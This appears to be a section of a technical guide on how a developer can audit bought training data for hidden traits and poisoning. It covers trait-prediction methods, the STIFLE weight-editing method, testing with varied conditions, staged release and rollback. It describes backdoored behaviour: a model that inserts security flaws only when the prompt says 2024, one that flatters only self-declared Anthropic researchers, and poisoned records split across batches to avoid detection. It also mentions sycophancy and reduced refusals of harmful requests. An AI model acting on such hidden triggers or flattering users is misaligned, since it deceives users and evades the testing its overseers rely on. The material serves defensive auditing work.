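In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the preferences a model would pick up from a dataset before training it. They ran the untrained model on each record, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. For one dataset, they predicted that the share of answers naming pandas as the favourite animal would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30%. For another, they predicted that preference for Ronald Reagan would rise from 9.4% to 22%, but it rose to 98.4%. They also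 predicted that preference for New York would rise from 75.8% to 83%, but it fell to 3.4%.

For the panda data, the prediction took about seven and a half minutes on one processor, while training took 42 minutes. At that scale, a developer might as well train the model.

For ranked answer pairs, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe a more informative method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to find which features were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen those features. On Dolci, a widely used public dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. They also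 predicted that Dolci would make models refuse fewer harmful requests, and tests after training confirmed it.

The purchase in the running example contains no rejected answers. The developer could instead compare the vendor's drafts with its own chatbot's answers to the same prompts, but the published results do not show how well that would work.

### STIFLE

Most of these methods work better when the tester has some idea what to look for. Egan and colleagues propose a method, STIFLE, that doesn't require this. It relies on the idea that a teacher's hidden trait has much the same effect on everything the teacher writes, while the skills a student learns vary with the task.

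1. The teacher produces m datasets for different tasks, such as code, summaries and lists of names.
2. The tester fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records the resulting change in its weights, Δⱼ.
3. The tester calculates the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix S that describes how much the changes vary around it in each direction.
4. The estimated trait direction is the average divided, in effect, by the variation:

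û = S⁻¹Δ̄ ÷ ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖, where S = (1 ÷ m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ.

Suppose only two directions matter, one for a trait and one for a skill. Across five datasets, the changes along the trait direction are 1.1, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and along the skill direction 2, 6, 4, 1 and 7. The average change points mostly towards the skill, with 4 against 1. But the variance is 0.012 for the trait and 5.2 for the skill, so dividing gives about 83 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill. The result points almost entirely at the trait. (Simple division works here because the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated.)

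The tester can then edit a fine-tuned model along this direction:

θ(α) = θ₀ + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û.

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, Δ for the change from fine-tuning, and ⟨Δ, û⟩ for how far that change goes in the suspect direction. Setting α to 0 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and setting it to 1 removes all of the change in that direction.

Egan and colleagues tested this on nine animal preferences and ten tasks, with 10,000 records for each task. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and used it to edit the model trained on the tenth. Some value of α up to 1 removed the preference with almost no loss of skill on the task.

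Much larger values of α made the model easier to diagnose. Between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when asked an unrelated question, such as the capital of France, so a tester would not have to guess that animals were involved. At higher values, it wrote nonsense. The preference's return is odd, because values above 1 push the model in the opposite direction. The model also mentioned the animal when asked which one it liked least, so the edit may amplify the animal's name more than any liking for it.

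The method has a proof that û points close to the trait under three main assumptions. The trait must appear in every weight change more consistently than any shared skill. Its strength must not rise and fall with those skills. The datasets must vary enough for the task-specific parts to cancel out.

The experiments covered one 7-billion-parameter model, small adapters, and animal preferences that came from an instruction. They did not cover traits that appear only under certain conditions. STIFLE also returns a direction even when no trait exists, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for data from an ordinary teacher.

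### Why the five batches are too similar

All five batches contain answers to household questions in the same format, so the skills they teach would be almost as consistent across batches as any trait. STIFLE would probably return something like "answers household questions in the vendor's style". The proof requires at least two more datasets than there are shared skills, but only the first two batches contain drafts from the exposed model, so the proof would not apply if those two shared even one skill.

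The developer can make better datasets itself. The drafting model's weights are downloadable and the vendor has supplied the system prompt, so the developer can have that model write 10,000 records for each of nine unrelated tasks. Because these records aren't part of the delivery, testing them could reveal a trait of the drafting model but not records that a freelancer poisoned. The method is also untested when the teacher (here, the drafting model) and the student are differently fine-tuned versions of one base model, as they are in this case. In the published experiments, the teacher was the student's own starting model with an added instruction.

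### Behaviour under an untested condition

A model can pass every test and still misbehave in situations the tests did not cover. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who only used prompts set in 2023 would have missed it, however many they tried.

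A model's behavior can also depend on who is asking. One model that Sheshadri and colleagues built gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behavior. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 attempts, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The developer should try this tool and vary dates, names, languages and professions in its tests, though it can't test every combination.

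### Cost, timing and a secret base model

The fine-tuning runs that Egler and colleagues paid for cost $120 on average, and a basic audit cost about $1. At those prices, the developer would spend about $2,400 on 20 models: five trial models and five controls for the full delivery, and the same for the drafts. Even if follow-up runs doubled that, the total would stay below 1% of the $500,000 order, not counting staff time. Training all the weights of a large model would cost much more.

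Training takes hours, so ten business days should be enough for the tests and one round of repeats if people read the inspection sample while the tests run, but five days would be tight.

The developer should train each new set of trial models on everything delivered so far, and test all the batches together before making the last payment, because testing each batch separately can miss poisoned records. If somebody spreads 250 poisoned records evenly over five batches, each contains 50, which may be too few to teach the behaviour.

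If the developer keeps its base model secret, it has to run the test itself. The vendor can't substitute a public model, because a clean result on a different base model is weak evidence of how the data will affect the developer's model. The vendor therefore can't check the result, even when the contract obliges it to replace drafts that fail an agreed test. The two could appoint an independent tester who works on the developer's computers under a confidentiality agreement and reports only the scores. Before training, the developer should give the tester hashes of the model, the settings and the test questions, so that the developer can't try several models and report only the worst result.

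### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will appear only once the model is in use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The update had done well in standard tests, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Bought data was not the reported cause, but a bad dataset could put a developer in the same position.

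The developer can limit the damage by giving the new model to perhaps 1% of users first and increasing the share over several weeks. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 conversations, and somebody still has to notice it. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for the same reason. The developer should keep the old model ready in order to switch back within minutes.

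Switching back helps only until the developer needs the improvements in the new model. It then has to retrain without the bad records, because Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a planted behaviour with certainty that no trace remains. For this it needs the copy of the original model that it kept in case of a rights dispute. It should also have kept:

- the hashes of all records in each training run, with their batch, worker or drafting model
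- the settings and seeds of each run
- a list of other models that trained on the chatbot's output, since they may have picked up the same trait

The developer should remove everything from the suspect source, not just the records that visibly show the fault. Bhalla and colleagues filtered objectionable fan fiction out of a set of ranked answers, but training on the rest still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it, probably because related material remained. In the running example, the developer would leave out all 8,000 drafts from the first two batches, ask the vendor to redraft them with the other model family, and test the replacements the same way.
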